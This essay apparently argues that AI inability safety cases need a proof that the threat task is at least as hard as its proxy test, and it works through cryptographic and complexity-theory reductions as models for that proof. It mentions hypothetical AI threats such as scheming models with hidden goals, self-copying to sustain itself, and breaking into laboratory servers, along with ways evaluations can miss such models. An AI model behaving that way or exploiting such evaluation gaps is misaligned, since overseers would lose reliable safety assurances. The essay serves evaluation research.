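# Security reductions as a model for arguing that an AI threat task is at least as hard as a proxy task

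## Why an inability argument needs a claim about which task is harder

In cryptography, a security reduction is a proof that breaking a scheme, such as a cipher or a digital signature, is at least as hard as solving some other problem. Cryptographers need such proofs because they can rarely prove directly that no attacker will succeed. They choose a problem that mathematicians have long failed to solve (the usual example is finding the prime factors of a very large number) and prove that any method of breaking the scheme would also yield a method of solving that problem. Anyone who believes the problem is hard then has a reason to believe the scheme is secure.

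Developers of AI models reason in a similar way when they argue that a model is too weak to be dangerous. They give the model a safe test, and if it fails, they conclude that it also can't do some harmful task. This conclusion follows only if the harmful task is at least as hard as the test, which is the kind of claim that a security reduction proves.

### Inability arguments

This reasoning usually appears in a safety case, a structured rationale that a system is unlikely to cause serious harm in the setting where its developer wants to use it. The nuclear, rail and aviation industries already write them. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) sorts the arguments available to an AI developer into four categories. By analogy, a diamond may be safe from a robber because he is in jail (control), because he does not steal (trustworthiness), because the head of the security service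 vouches for the diamond's safety (deference), or because he is an infant who cannot walk yet (inability). In an inability argument, the developer claims that the model cannot cause the harm, even without safeguards. Clymer and colleagues want this claim to hold even for a model with substantial computing power on an unmonitored server.

The UK AI Security Institute's *Safety case template for 'inability' arguments* points out that anyone who uses capability tests to show that a system is safe is already implicitly making an inability argument. It summarises a cyber template from *Safety case template for frontier AI* by Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024).

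Developers are relying less on inability arguments. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) predicted that early safety cases would rely on inability and that later ones would move on as models crossed the thresholds of dangerous capability. This shift has begun in biology. According to *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load bearing*, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI have all conceded that their most powerful models might substantially help extremists make biological weapons, and they now rely on safeguards instead. But a control argument, in the scheme of Clymer and colleagues, has the same structure as an inability argument, with "cannot cause the harm" replaced by "cannot get past the safeguards".

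### The threat task and the proxy task

The threat task is the harmful real-world task that a developer claims its model cannot do, such as helping an amateur make a pathogen, or breaking into a company's servers and copying their contents. Evaluators rarely test it directly. For some threats, a successful test would cause much or all of the catastrophe. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, points out that evaluators cannot observe whether an amateur with an AI system manages to build a biological weapon, but can check whether the system helps that amateur pass a multiple-choice test on synthesising a pathogen. *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (Balesni, Hobbhahn and colleagues, 2024) notes that tasks are also hard to simulate when they run for a long time or involve large systems and many people.

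Evaluators judge a model's ability at the threat task by its result on a proxy task that they can test safely. Clymer and colleagues give three illustrative pairs. If the threat is that terrorists get a detailed recipe for a biological weapon from a chatbot, the proxy is scoring above 50% on a set of questions about weapon development. If the threat is that a model makes money online to sustain itself and copies itself, the proxy is setting up an account on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs. If the threat is that a model breaks into a laboratory's servers, the proxy is spotting weaknesses in a login system when given a list of relevant information.

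### The inference in three lines

Stripped down, the reasoning from proxy to threat runs like this:

1. *Comparison.* Any model that can do the threat task can do the proxy task.
2. *Test result.* This model cannot do the proxy task.
3. *Conclusion.* This model cannot do the threat task.

The argument is valid by modus tollens, so a critic has to attack either the comparison of the two tasks' difficulty or the test result. Evaluators get the test result by testing the model on the proxy task, and its reliability depends on how well they elicited the model's abilities. They cannot establish the comparison the same way, because they never see a model do the threat task.

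The comparison is the claim that the threat task is at least as hard as the proxy, which means that every model that can do the threat task can also do the proxy. If T is the set of all models that can do the threat task and P is the set of all models that can do the proxy, the comparison holds when T is a subset of P. P may also contain models that cannot do the threat task.

Suppose the threat task is beating a chess grandmaster. One possible proxy is finishing a game without an illegal move. Anyone who can beat a grandmaster can do that, so a program that keeps making illegal moves cannot beat one, and we can conclude this without a match. Another possible proxy is beating the grandmaster after removing one's own queen from the board before the first move. This is harder than the threat task, and a program that fails it may still win on even terms. When the proxy is harder than the threat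 task, models that can do the threat task may fail the proxy too, so failing it does not show that a model is incapable of the threat task.

A very easy proxy makes it safer to claim that the threat task is at least as hard, but models soon pass it, and then it can't support an inability argument. For example, anyone who can write instructions for making a weapon can write a grammatical sentence, but every current model can do that too. A useful proxy is one that the threat task requires and that current models still fail.

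In their general account, Clymer and colleagues correctly say that evaluators should design proxies so that a model unable to do them also cannot carry out the harmful strategy. Their examples meet this standard less well. A model that cannot open a Mechanical Turk account could still earn money online. A model that knew one recipe in detail but little else about the subject could score below 50% on a broad set of questions and still provide the recipe.

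The comparison can also have more than one step. Google DeepMind's safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) examined, starts from the claim that a model pursuing hidden goals could cause severe harm only if it had both a high level of stealth and an awareness of its own situation. This helps the developer, who only has to use proxy tests to show that the model lacks one of these abilities. But the harm must require the ability, and a model with the ability must succeed at the proxy. A gap at either step could lead the developer to judge a dangerous model safe. Balesni and colleagues found such a gap in a related claim, that a model unable to reason its way to a covert plan will not cause the harms they associate with covert plans. The claim can fail because a person could fine-tune the model to carry out a plan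 that it could never have devised.

### A good predictor is not a necessary condition

Evaluators often defend a proxy task by showing that it predicts the ability they care about, but this does not show that the threat task is at least as hard as the proxy. Among human chess players, a written quiz on openings would probably predict playing strength well, because people who play seriously also study. A chess engine did not learn the game that way, and it can beat every grandmaster without being able to answer any of the quiz questions. Since AI systems may acquire skills differently from people, a correlation measured on people, or on last year's models, is weak evidence about what a new model must be able to do.

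Some invented numbers show how far apart the two properties can be. Suppose that somebody knew the truth about 100 models:

| | Passes the proxy | Fails the proxy |
|---|---|---|
| Can do the threat task | 6 | 4 |
| Cannot do the threat task | 4 | 86 |

The proxy gives the right verdict on 92 of the 100 models, but four of the ten dangerous models fail it, so a developer who declared every failing model safe would be wrong about those four. The comparison in the three-line inference holds only if the top right cell is empty, meaning that no dangerous model fails the proxy. The proxy can correlate with danger as long as that cell contains fewer models than chance would predict.

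Published standards for proxies do not always require an empty cell for models that fail the proxy but can do the threat task. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, propose that a proxy should first show strong predictive performance on similar tasks, for example an R² above 0.25 on fresh data, before anyone extends its findings to the dangerous task. R² is the share of the variation in one score that another score accounts for. For the invented table it is about 0.31, which is above that threshold. Vaccaro and colleagues are trying to estimate how much a model adds to what people can already do, and a forecast with known error is suitable for that. An inability argument needs a different standard because R² penalises a missed danger and a false alarm equally, whereas Vaccaro and colleagues themselves hold that a missed danger is worse. Balesni and colleagues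 also frame their requirement as prediction when they require that performance in tests "reliably predicts" behaviour in deployment.

An inability argument doesn't need certainty about which task is harder. A developer can claim only that almost any model that can do the threat task can do the proxy, and make the conclusion correspondingly less certain. The developer then needs to estimate what fraction of models capable of the threat task would fail the proxy (four in ten in the table). The proxy's overall accuracy is a poor guide to this fraction when capable models are rare.

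### Proxy validity as a declared assumption

*Declare and Justify*, by Barnett and Thiergart, argues that a safety case should explicitly state and justify the assumptions beneath its evaluations. One of these is proxy validity. In a later paper that builds on this one, *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024), they write that evaluators have to assume that their test tasks are "a good proxy" for what a model would do outside the test. If a model answers 60% of a standard set of cybersecurity questions, evaluators can expect about the same on further questions from that set, but real attacks don't come from it. Barnett and Thiergart think the assumption can fail if the proxy tasks are too narrow, or if a model in an unconstrained setting finds an approach that the evaluators never tested. The second possibility is a direct counterexample to the claim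 that the threat task is at least as hard as the proxy task, since a model that takes a new route to the harm need not have the skill that the proxy measures.

The phrase "a good proxy" could mean that performance on the two tasks is correlated, or that any model able to do the threat task can also do the proxy task. A developer could therefore declare the assumption without saying which it means. For an inability argument, the developer needs to name the threat task and the proxy task, and explain why no model could do the threat task without being able to do the proxy task.

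Stein-Perlman (2025), in *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, reviewed published results from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic and found that the companies usually did not explain why the results indicated safety. For instance, OpenAI's o3 model matched or clearly beat human experts on three of four biology tests, but OpenAI did not explain why it still judged that the model lacked dangerous capabilities.

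A passage from Anthropic that Stein-Perlman quotes comes much closer to making this comparison. Anthropic described one group of hacking puzzles as "rule-out evaluations" and consistent success at them as "likely a minimum requirement" for meaningful help in cyber operations. Its reason was that real systems run more complex software, change quickly and resist repeated attempts at intrusion. This supports the claim that breaking into real software is harder than solving the puzzles. It does less to rule out that a model that fails them could help attackers in another way, such as by writing emails that trick employees into giving up their passwords.

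### The correspondence with cryptography, and the implication run backwards

In a security reduction, breaking the cryptographic scheme corresponds to the threat task in an inability argument, and the reference problem corresponds to the proxy task.

| | Security reduction | Inability argument |
|---|---|---|
| Feared event | Breaking the scheme | Threat task |
| Yardstick | Reference problem | Proxy task |
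| Comparison | Any attacker who breaks the scheme yields a solver for the reference problem | Any model that can do the threat task can do the proxy task |
| Second premise | No solver with realistic resources exists | This model cannot do the proxy task |
| Conclusion | No attacker with realistic resources breaks the scheme | This model cannot do the threat task |

The cryptographic and AI arguments are alike only in form. Cryptographers show that one task is at least as hard as another by writing down a procedure that turns an attacker into a solver, while AI evaluators usually rely on judgement. The second premise in the cryptographic argument also covers every possible solver within the stated limits, while an AI test result covers a single model.

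The most common mistake in both fields is to argue the implication in the wrong direction. In cryptography, this means proving that anyone who could solve the reference problem could break the scheme. Such a proof shows only that breaking the scheme is no harder than solving the reference problem. A different attack might still break the scheme even if the reference problem is hard. In AI evaluation, the corresponding mistake is to justify a proxy task by arguing that any model able to do it could also do the threat task.

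The mistake is easy to make because proxy tests have two uses. Evaluators typically work out how a model could cause harm, design proxies for those routes, try hard to get the model to do them, and hold back the release if it succeeds. When a proxy is used as an alarm like this, the backwards implication, from proxy to threat, is the right one, and a proxy that only a dangerous model could pass is ideal. When the model fails, the same evaluators are tempted to take the result as reassurance, which needs the implication from threat to proxy. In the chess example, a program that can beat a grandmaster while playing without its queen can surely do so with it, so success on that proxy is an excellent alarm. But failure is little evidence that a program can't beat a grandmaster in an ordinary game, since the world champion would fail the proxy too.

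## How complexity theory shows that one problem is at least as hard as another

Complexity theory, a branch of computer science, classifies problems by how much computation they require. Researchers compare problems using a reduction, a procedure that turns any method for solving one problem into a method for solving another. Security reductions are the cryptographic version. Some of the properties that make this comparison work in complexity theory do not hold for a single AI model.

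### Decision problems and polynomial time

A decision problem is a yes-or-no question about an input, such as whether a given number is prime. Each input is an instance of the problem. An algorithm solves the problem only if it answers every instance correctly.

An algorithm runs in polynomial time if the number of steps it takes on an input of length n is at most a constant times some fixed power of n. For an input of length 100, an algorithm that takes n³ steps needs a million steps, while one that takes 2ⁿ steps needs about 10³⁰. The class P contains the decision problems that some polynomial-time algorithm solves. NP contains the decision problems for which every yes answer has a proof that a polynomial-time algorithm can check. Every problem in P is also in NP. Most researchers believe that NP contains problems outside P, but nobody has proved it.

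### Mapping reductions and oracle reductions

A mapping reduction from problem A to problem B is a polynomial-time procedure f that turns each instance x of A into an instance f(x) of B, such that the answer to x is yes exactly when the answer to f(x) is yes. Anyone with a fast algorithm for B can then solve A quickly by converting the instance, running the algorithm for B, and returning its answer. So B is at least as hard as A. According to the blog Computational Complexity (2005), the definition comes from a 1972 paper by Richard Karp, and people often call these Karp reductions.

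The wording "A reduces to B" misleads many newcomers because it sounds as if B were the simpler problem. The textbook chapter *Polynomial-time reductions* offers the mnemonic "if pigs could whistle then horses could fly", where the whistling pig is a fast algorithm for B and the flying horse is a fast algorithm for A. A fast algorithm for B would give a fast algorithm for A, so if A has none, neither does B. In an inability argument, the threat task is B and the proxy task is A, so the evaluator has to show how to turn each proxy instance into an instance of the threat task.

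Stephen Cook's 1971 paper *The Complexity of Theorem-Proving Procedures* had already used a more permissive definition, the oracle reduction. In an oracle reduction from A to B, the algorithm for A may consult an imaginary device, the oracle, that answers any instance of B instantly and correctly. The algorithm can ask many questions, choose later ones based on earlier answers, and do further work on what it learns. For example, an algorithm with an oracle that decides whether a logical formula can be made true can also find values that make it true. It asks whether the formula still has a solution with the first variable set to true, sets that variable to true if so and false if not, and goes on to the next. A mapping reduction is the special case in which the algorithm makes one call to the oracle and returns its answer, as lecture slides from the University of Washington put it.

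Unlike an oracle, which never errs, an AI model often gives wrong answers. If a procedure calls a model 20 times and needs every answer to be correct, and the model is right 95% of the time with independent errors, the procedure succeeds in only about 36% of attempts. A comparison of tasks that relies on many calls to the model is therefore weaker than one that relies on a single call.

Threat tasks usually require a model to produce something, such as a working attack on a server, rather than answer yes or no. For such problems, the University of Wollongong's *Entry to Security Reduction* describes a reduction in two steps, turning the instance of A into an instance of B and then turning the solution of B back into a solution of A. An evaluator would need both steps. If a model's success at the threat task doesn't yield an answer that the proxy's scoring accepts, the model can be dangerous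 and still fail the proxy.

### A worked example: from 3-SAT to independent set

The standard starting point for reductions is 3-SAT. An instance is a formula made of clauses joined by "and". Each clause is three literals joined by "or", and a literal is a variable or its negation. The formula is satisfiable if some choice of true and false for the variables makes the whole formula true, and the problem is to decide whether it is.

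An instance of the independent set problem is a graph (a set of points, called vertices, some of which are joined by lines, called edges) and a number k. The question is whether the graph has k vertices with no edge between any two of them. Mount (2025), in *NP-Completeness*, compares this to inviting as many friends as possible to a party when some pairs don't get along.

Take the formula (x or y or z) and (not x or y or not z). The reduction builds a graph from it as follows:

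1. For each literal in each clause, draw a vertex. This gives six vertices: x, y and z for the first clause, and not-x, y and not-z for the second.
2. Join the three vertices of each clause to one another, which makes two triangles.
3. Join every pair of vertices whose literals contradict each other. There are two such pairs, x with not-x and z with not-z. The two y vertices agree, so they get no edge.
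4. Set k to the number of clauses, which is 2.

The reduction is correct if the formula is satisfiable exactly when the graph has an independent set of size 2, and the proof has to cover both directions.

Suppose first that the formula is satisfiable, so some assignment makes at least one literal true in each clause. We can pick one true literal from each clause and take its vertex. The two vertices lie in different triangles, so no triangle edge joins them. Their literals can't contradict each other, because the same assignment makes both true. The vertices therefore form an independent set of size 2. For example, if x is true and y and z are false, the true literals are x in the first clause and not-z in the second, and no edge joins their vertices.

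Now suppose that the graph has an independent set of size 2. Any two vertices in the same triangle share an edge, so the set must contain one vertex from each triangle. We can make the two corresponding literals true, because an edge joins every contradictory pair and no two vertices in the set share an edge. Each clause then has a true literal, so the formula is satisfied whatever values the remaining variables take. For example, if the set consists of the two y vertices, then y is true, and x and z can take any value.

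The same proof works for any number of clauses. The conversion preserves the answer but not the number of solutions. This graph has seven independent sets of size 2, while six of the eight assignments satisfy the formula.

A reduction can fail if half of its proof is left out. Suppose the reduction from 3-SAT to independent set omitted the edges between contradictory literals. The first half of the proof would still hold, because a satisfiable formula would still yield an independent set of the required size. But every unsatisfiable formula would yield one too, since one could pick any vertex from each triangle. An algorithm for independent set would always answer yes on these graphs, so its answers would be useless for deciding 3-SAT. An evaluator who checks only that easy cases of the proxy correspond to easy cases of the threat task makes the same omission.

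Mount also stresses that the conversion never tries to find out whether the formula is satisfiable, and that it treats every literal alike. If the conversion could solve the problem, the algorithm for independent set would be unnecessary, and the reduction would not show that independent set is hard. An evaluation would have the same fault if a human expert solved the proxy task while converting it into the threat task.

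### Why the ordering holds together

Reductions compose, so if A reduces to B and B reduces to C, then A reduces to C. One runs the first conversion and then the second, and two polynomial-time conversions run in sequence still take polynomial time. For example, suppose the first conversion takes n² steps on an input of length n. Its output has at most n² symbols, because writing each symbol takes a step. If the second takes the cube of its input's length, it needs at most (n²)³ = n⁶ steps, so the total is at most n² + n⁶.

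The same calculation shows that P is closed under reductions, meaning that if B is in P and A reduces to B, then A is in P too. Aalto University's *Computational Complexity Theory* gives the combined running time as about T₁(n) + T₂(T₁(n)), where T₁(n) is the number of steps the conversion takes and T₂(n) is the number the algorithm for B takes. This sum is polynomial when T₁ and T₂ are. Therefore, if A has no polynomial-time algorithm, neither does any problem that A reduces to.

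Because reductions compose, researchers did not have to prove each problem's hardness from scratch. Cook showed that every problem in NP reduces to satisfiability, a question about logical formulas. This made satisfiability the first problem known to be NP-complete, meaning that it is in NP and at least as hard as every other problem in NP. Karp then used chains of reductions from satisfiability to show that 21 other problems are NP-complete, and others extended the list to thousands. The results do not rule out polynomial-time algorithms for these problems, but if any one of them had such an algorithm, all of them would.

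The method doesn't rank every pair of problems by difficulty. Cook reported that he could not reduce satisfiability to the problem of recognising prime numbers. In *Reducibility Among Combinatorial Problems*, Karp (2010) recalls his frustration at failing to classify that problem, linear programming, and the problem of deciding whether two graphs have the same structure. Other researchers later found polynomial-time algorithms for recognising primes and for linear programming.

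An inability argument can go from threat to proxy through an intermediate task. If both links hold without exception, they compose just as reductions do, but if each holds only for most models, they may not compose at all. Suppose ten models can do the threat task, and nine of those can do the intermediate task. A hundred models, including those nine, can do the intermediate task, and 90 of the hundred pass the proxy. Each link is 90% reliable, yet the nine models that can do both the threat task and the intermediate task could all be among the ten that fail the proxy. A developer whose links hold only for most models therefore has to check directly whether models that can do the threat task pass the proxy.

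### The abilities of a single model are not closed under reductions

P is closed under polynomial-time reductions because it contains every problem that some polynomial-time algorithm solves, and a polynomial-time conversion followed by a polynomial-time solver is such an algorithm. An AI model, by contrast, is one fixed system, and this is the most important difference between complexity theory and AI evaluation. Suppose a simple procedure converts the proxy task into the threat task, and a model can do the threat task. The procedure and the model together can then do the proxy task, but the model alone may fail it because it doesn't come up with the procedure or makes mistakes carrying it out. Evaluators who concluded from this failure that the model could not do the threat task would be wrong, even though the proxy does reduce to the threat task.

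Finding a reduction can be difficult. *The Karp Dataset* (2025), a collection of 90 reductions for training and testing language models, treats it as a high-level reasoning task. Language models can also fail when they are given the right procedure. In *When LLMs Stop Following Steps*, Panda, Kadasi and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models two numbers and a written list of arithmetic steps, such as "add the first two values, then subtract the second from the result", and asked for the final value. On average, the models' first answers were right 63% of the time for 5-step lists and 20% of the time for 95-step lists. Accuracy dropped by about a further 24 percentage points when a step could refer to values from up to seven steps earlier instead of only the latest ones. In many failures, the model stopped early or gave no answer.

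These openly available models worked in text, so the results are weaker evidence about models that can run code. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a "knowing-doing gap", in which a model writes a correct program for a problem but makes errors when it tries to follow the program itself. Running the program in an external interpreter avoids these errors. Whether a model can carry out a reduction therefore depends partly on its harness, the software and tools around it during an evaluation.

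Some of the gap remains when someone else does the conversion. Zhang, Chen and Chen (2026), in *Satisfiability Solving with LLMs*, gave 12 models logical formulas and also the same formulas converted into vertex cover, which asks for a set of vertices that touches every edge. The vertices left out of a cover always form an independent set, so vertex cover is closely related to independent set. A system that solved both problems would always give the same verdict on a formula and its graph. Most of the models gave matching verdicts on more than 80% of instances, though in some of these both verdicts were wrong. Where the verdicts differed, the one on the formula was more likely to be right.

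Models also differ in how much they gain from a given procedure. *From Execution to Capability* (2026) gave written procedures to two models, one with 27 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and one with 9 billion. On unseen scientific programming problems, the procedures raised the larger model's accuracy from 3.3% to 13.3%, while the smaller model gained much less. So an evaluator who finds that one model can't exploit a conversion has learned little about whether another model can.

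One response is to say that a model can do a task if it succeeds with the help of some efficient procedure wrapped around it. Closure then roughly holds again, because adding the conversion to any wrapper that gets the model to do the threat task produces a wrapper that gets it to do the proxy. This definition also suits an inability argument better, because a criminal with a dangerous model could write scripts for it. But it requires a much stronger test result. Evaluators would have to show that no efficient wrapper gets the model through the proxy, and they can only try some of them. At a minimum, they should give the model the conversion from proxy to threat, if they know one, and the tools to run it.

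### Worst cases and typical cases

An NP-complete problem is hard in the worst case. If P and NP differ, every fast algorithm for it gets some instances wrong, but those instances may be rare. The formula in the example above is trivial, since setting y to true satisfies both clauses. Whole families of instances can be easy too. Cook noted that his version of the problem can be solved in polynomial time when each group has at most two literals instead of three. Evaluators who restrict a threat task to special cases to make it testable may likewise remove what made it hard.

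The difficulty of randomly generated formulas depends heavily on how the test's author samples them. Zhang and colleagues generated 3-SAT formulas with 75 variables and varied the ratio of clauses to variables. Almost every formula is satisfiable at low ratios, and almost none is at high ratios. A conventional solver has to search hardest in between, near a ratio of 4.26. The choice of ratio can also distort a score. The models in the study tended to call every formula satisfiable, which scores well wherever satisfiable formulas are common. Zhang and colleagues therefore tested them on pairs of nearly identical formulas, one satisfiable and one not, and gave credit only for getting both right.

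*Did the Problem Actually Get Harder* (2026) tested how well complexity classes predict what AI models find hard. It paired NP-complete problems with polynomial-time twins that differ in one structural detail, such as colouring a graph with three colours instead of two. Twelve models solved 35.4% of the NP-complete problems at the first attempt and 63.8% of the twins. This ordering matches the theory, but running time doesn't seem to be the main reason for it, because a tenfold longer time limit raised the success rate only from 28.5% to 31.9%. Most failures came from programs that were wrong or didn't run. The models also failed more than a third of the problems that are easy in theory.

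In the mid-1970s, Karp tried to study how simple methods perform on instances drawn from probability distributions. By his account, the work succeeded technically but had limited influence because nobody could show that the sampled instances were representative of those that arise in practice. Evaluators face the same difficulty whenever they draw test tasks from a set they made. If a model fails all 50 tasks in a random sample, they can say with 95% confidence that it would solve fewer than about 6% of tasks drawn the same way, but that figure doesn't extend to real threat tasks.

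For a few problems, mathematicians can prove that typical instances are about as hard as the worst ones. They use a worst-case to average-case reduction, which converts any instance into random ones. For example, the powers of 3 leave remainders of 3, 2, 6, 4, 5 and 1 after division by 7, and then the sequence repeats. The discrete logarithm problem is to find which power produced a given remainder, and cryptographers use it with enormous numbers. To find the power that gives 6, we can choose a random shift, say 4, and multiply 6 by 3⁴, which leaves a remainder of 3, or 3¹. Subtracting the shift from this power gives 1 − 4 = −3, which is equivalent to 3 because the sequence repeats every six steps. We can check that 3³ leaves a remainder of 6. Because the shift was random, the number given to the solver was also random, whatever the original number was. Answers are easy to check, so a solver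 that works on only 1% of instances can solve any instance after about 100 attempts on average. Therefore, if some instances are hard, no fast solver succeeds on even 1% of random ones.

Some problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) have a guarantee of this type, though with a considerable loss of strength. No one has such a reduction for an NP-complete problem, and there are formal obstacles to one. One obstacle, discussed in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs from NP-hardness* (2025), is that a broad type of reduction from NP-hard problems to learning from random examples would overturn a widely held belief about complexity classes. The paper avoids this obstacle by considering only learners that have a limited number of examples, and its reduction fails for learners with many more.

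When both problems consist of random samples, a reduction must also match the distributions. As *Efficient reductions from a Gaussian source with applications to statistical-computational tradeoffs* (2025) explains, it has to transform a sample from one source into something that resembles a sample from the other, without changing the quantity to be estimated. In a test, converted proxy tasks should therefore look like the threat tasks a model would meet in the world. This is harder because criminals can choose their targets. Someone who wants to break into a company can try many and needs only one with weak defences. An inability argument should therefore compare the proxy with the easiest version of the threat task that would still cause serious harm. Evidence that the threat task is hard on average or in the worst case isn't enough.

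### When the exact running time matters

Polynomial-time reductions are too coarse to compare easy problems. If A is in P, the conversion can solve A and output a fixed instance of B with the same answer, so A reduces to almost anything. Fine-grained reductions avoid this by accounting for the conversion's exact running time and the size of its output.

The 3-SAT example is economical in this sense, since m clauses become 3m vertices. Lukas' Notes, a personal collection of study notes, explains that an algorithm for independent set whose running time grew more slowly than exponentially in the number of vertices would give one for 3-SAT too, and most complexity theorists conjecture that none exists. This conclusion would not follow if the conversion produced m² vertices, because an algorithm taking 2^√N steps on N vertices would then take 2ᵐ steps on the converted formula, which is consistent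 with the conjecture.

This fine-grained analysis applies to nearly all AI tests, because the tasks have fixed sizes and the model has a fixed budget of time and money. Suppose a model could carry out a threat task in ten hours, and converting the proxy task into the threat task takes another half hour. The reduction then shows that the model could do the proxy in ten and a half hours. If the evaluators stop it after two hours, it could fail the proxy and still be able to carry out the threat.

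## How a security reduction turns an attacker into a problem solver

A security reduction compares breaking a scheme with solving a reference problem, much as the reductions above compare one problem with another. Breaking a scheme is more complicated than answering a question, because an attacker may succeed only some of the time and may exchange messages with the scheme's users before trying to break it. Cryptographers therefore have to specify what an attacker may do and what counts as a break before they can prove anything.

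*Introduction to Security Reduction*, a set of lecture slides from the University of Wollongong, describes the usual steps of a reduction. The cryptographer assumes that some attacker breaks the scheme, and uses an instance of the reference problem to build a simulated copy of the scheme for that attacker to target. She then extracts the solution to the instance from the attacker's output and works out how often the whole procedure succeeds.

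### The security game

A security game describes an attack exactly, as a contest between the attacker and a challenger, a program that stands in for the scheme's honest users. In *Universal Reductions* (Chan, Freitag and Pass, 2022), the challenger sends a random challenge, such as the product of two large primes, and the attacker tries to make the challenger accept, in this case by sending back the primes. The exchange may take many rounds.

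The rules of the game fix how much access the attacker has and what counts as winning. Goldwasser, Micali and Rivest (1988), in *A Digital Signature Scheme Secure Against Adaptive Chosen-Message Attacks*, ranked both for digital signatures. Attackers range from one who knows only the public key, which anyone can use to check signatures, to one who can have the key's owner sign messages of the attacker's choice, picking each after seeing the earlier signatures. Outcomes range from computing the secret key, the worst for the owner, to forging a signature on a single message, perhaps a meaningless one. The best guarantee rules out even this single forgery by the strongest attacker. Goldwasser and her co-authors complained that people had called schemes secure without saying against what kind of attack, so it was no surprise when unforeseen attacks broke them.

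A threat task needs the same precision. "Helping an amateur make a pathogen" leaves open what advice and equipment the amateur already has and how many failed attempts are allowed. Until evaluators specify these details, they can't tell whether a proxy task is harder or easier than the threat task.

The attacker's success probability is the chance that the challenger accepts, taken over the random choices of both attacker and challenger. If the attacker only has to guess between two possibilities, cryptographers count just the excess over one half. Rogaway (2007), in *Formalizing Human Ignorance*, notes that cryptographers who work with exact numbers never need a threshold for calling a scheme secure. They state how much success a given amount of computing could achieve and leave the user to judge whether that is acceptable.

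### Factoring 77 with a square-root finder

*Digitalized Signatures and Public Key Functions as Intractable as Factorization* (Rabin, 1979) contains one of the earliest security reductions, and it is short enough to work through by hand. In a slightly simplified version of the paper's signature scheme, the owner of a key publishes a number N and keeps its two prime factors secret. To sign a message, the owner converts it into a number m and finds a square root of m modulo N, which is a number whose square leaves remainder m when divided by N. Anyone can check the signature by squaring it modulo N. Finding the root is easy for someone who knows the primes and, as far as anyone knows, very hard for everyone else.

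Rabin proved that any method of finding square roots modulo N also yields a method of factoring N. Suppose we want to factor 77, and we have an attacker that finds square roots modulo 77.

1. Pick a random number r, say 10, and square it. Since 100 = 77 + 23, the remainder is 23.
2. Give the attacker 77 as the public key and ask for a square root of 23. Keep r hidden.
3. Suppose the attacker returns 45. This is a correct root, because 45² = 2025 = 26 × 77 + 23.
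4. Compute the greatest common divisor of 45 − 10 and 77. It is 7, so the factors are 7 and 11.

Step 4 works because 45² and 10² leave the same remainder when divided by 77, so 77 divides 45² − 10², which equals (45 − 10) × (45 + 10), or 35 × 55. But 77 divides neither 35 nor 55, so one of its primes must divide 35 and the other must divide 55. Euclid's algorithm finds a greatest common divisor quickly without factoring the numbers, even when they have hundreds of digits.

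This example shows the cryptographer's three constructive jobs. We embed the reference problem instance by presenting 77 as the public key. We simulate the scheme by sending 23, which looks exactly like the challenge in the real game, a random square modulo N. We then extract the answer by taking the greatest common divisor.

The procedure fails on some attempts because 23 has four square roots modulo 77, namely 10, 32, 45 and 67. The attacker sees only 23, and we could have started from any of the four with equal probability. If the attacker returns 45, the result depends on which of them we picked:

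| Our hidden r | 45 − r | Greatest common divisor with 77 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 35 | 7 | Factored |
| 32 | 13 | 1 | Nothing learned |
| 45 | 0 | 77 | Nothing learned |
| 67 | −22 | 11 | Factored |

The same happens with any other root. Two of the four possible values of r lead to a factor, so each correct answer from the attacker gives us a factor with probability one half. Even an attacker designed to make the reduction fail could not lower this probability, because it cannot tell which of the four values we chose. With a fresh r each time, the chance of ten failures in a row is 1 in 1,024. In the lecture slides *Security Models*, Villar (2025) counts the reduction's extra work as one squaring and one greatest common divisor. The halved success probability is a mild example of a loss factor.

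Rabin's argument also covers attackers that rarely succeed. If a method finds roots for only one square in a thousand, we can keep drawing new values of r, abandoning any attempt that takes too long, and expect to factor N after about 2,000 calls. So if factoring N is infeasible, no practical method forges signatures on even a thousandth of the possible messages. Rabin thought this mattered commercially, because a forger could otherwise search by computer for payment instructions that the method could sign.

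Rabin noted that only the backwards implication was known for RSA, the scheme that Rivest, Shamir and Adleman had published the year before. Anyone who can factor the public number can break RSA, but someone might be able to break it without factoring that number.

### When the owner of the key plays the attacker

Rabin's proof covers a game in which the attacker cannot ask the owner for anything. If it can, the reduction itself becomes an attack. The attacker picks r = 10, asks the owner to sign 23, receives 45, and computes the factor 7. The owner can find roots because she knows the primes, so she fills the role that the attacker has in Rabin's proof. Goldwasser and colleagues describe this attack for signatures. It works equally well when the same function is used for encryption and the attacker can get messages decrypted, since decrypting also means extracting a root.

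Rabin had noticed the danger and proposed that the signer add a random suffix, for example of 60 bits, to each message and scramble the result before taking the root, so that nobody else can choose the number whose root the signer takes. Goldwasser and colleagues observed that this repair prevents the attack but also invalidates the proof. A forger against the repaired scheme no longer gives us roots of numbers that we choose, so we can't use the forger to factor. Cryptographers came to believe that no scheme could both have such a proof and stay secure when an attacker can request signatures, until Goldwasser and her co-authors constructed one. Their signer publishes two numbers instead of one, and a forger would enable us to factor one of them, but the signer's own signatures would not.

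A signature scheme that Leslie Lamport proposed in the 1970s is a simpler example of how a reduction can answer an attacker's requests. It uses a one-way function f, which is easy to compute but hard to invert, and each key signs only one message. To sign three-bit messages, the owner picks six secret numbers, one for a 0 and one for a 1 in each position, and publishes f of each. The signature on 101 consists of the secrets for a 1 in the first position, a 0 in the second, and a 1 in the third.

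Suppose we have a number y and want to find an x with f(x) = y. We create five of the secrets ourselves and put y in the published list at a random one of the six places. Then we run the forger:

- The forger asks for a signature on one message. We can provide it unless the message uses the secret at y's place, which we don't know. The chance that we can answer is one half.
- The forger then signs a different message. It differs from the first in at least one position, so the forger must produce at least one secret that we haven't revealed. There are three of these, and the chance that the forger produces the one for y is at least one third.

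So if the forger always succeeds, we find x with probability at least 1/6. For messages of λ bits, Chan and colleagues give the general bound as 1/(2λ) times the forger's success probability. The argument works only if y looks like the other five published values. If the forger could spot y, it could avoid that place and we would never find x.

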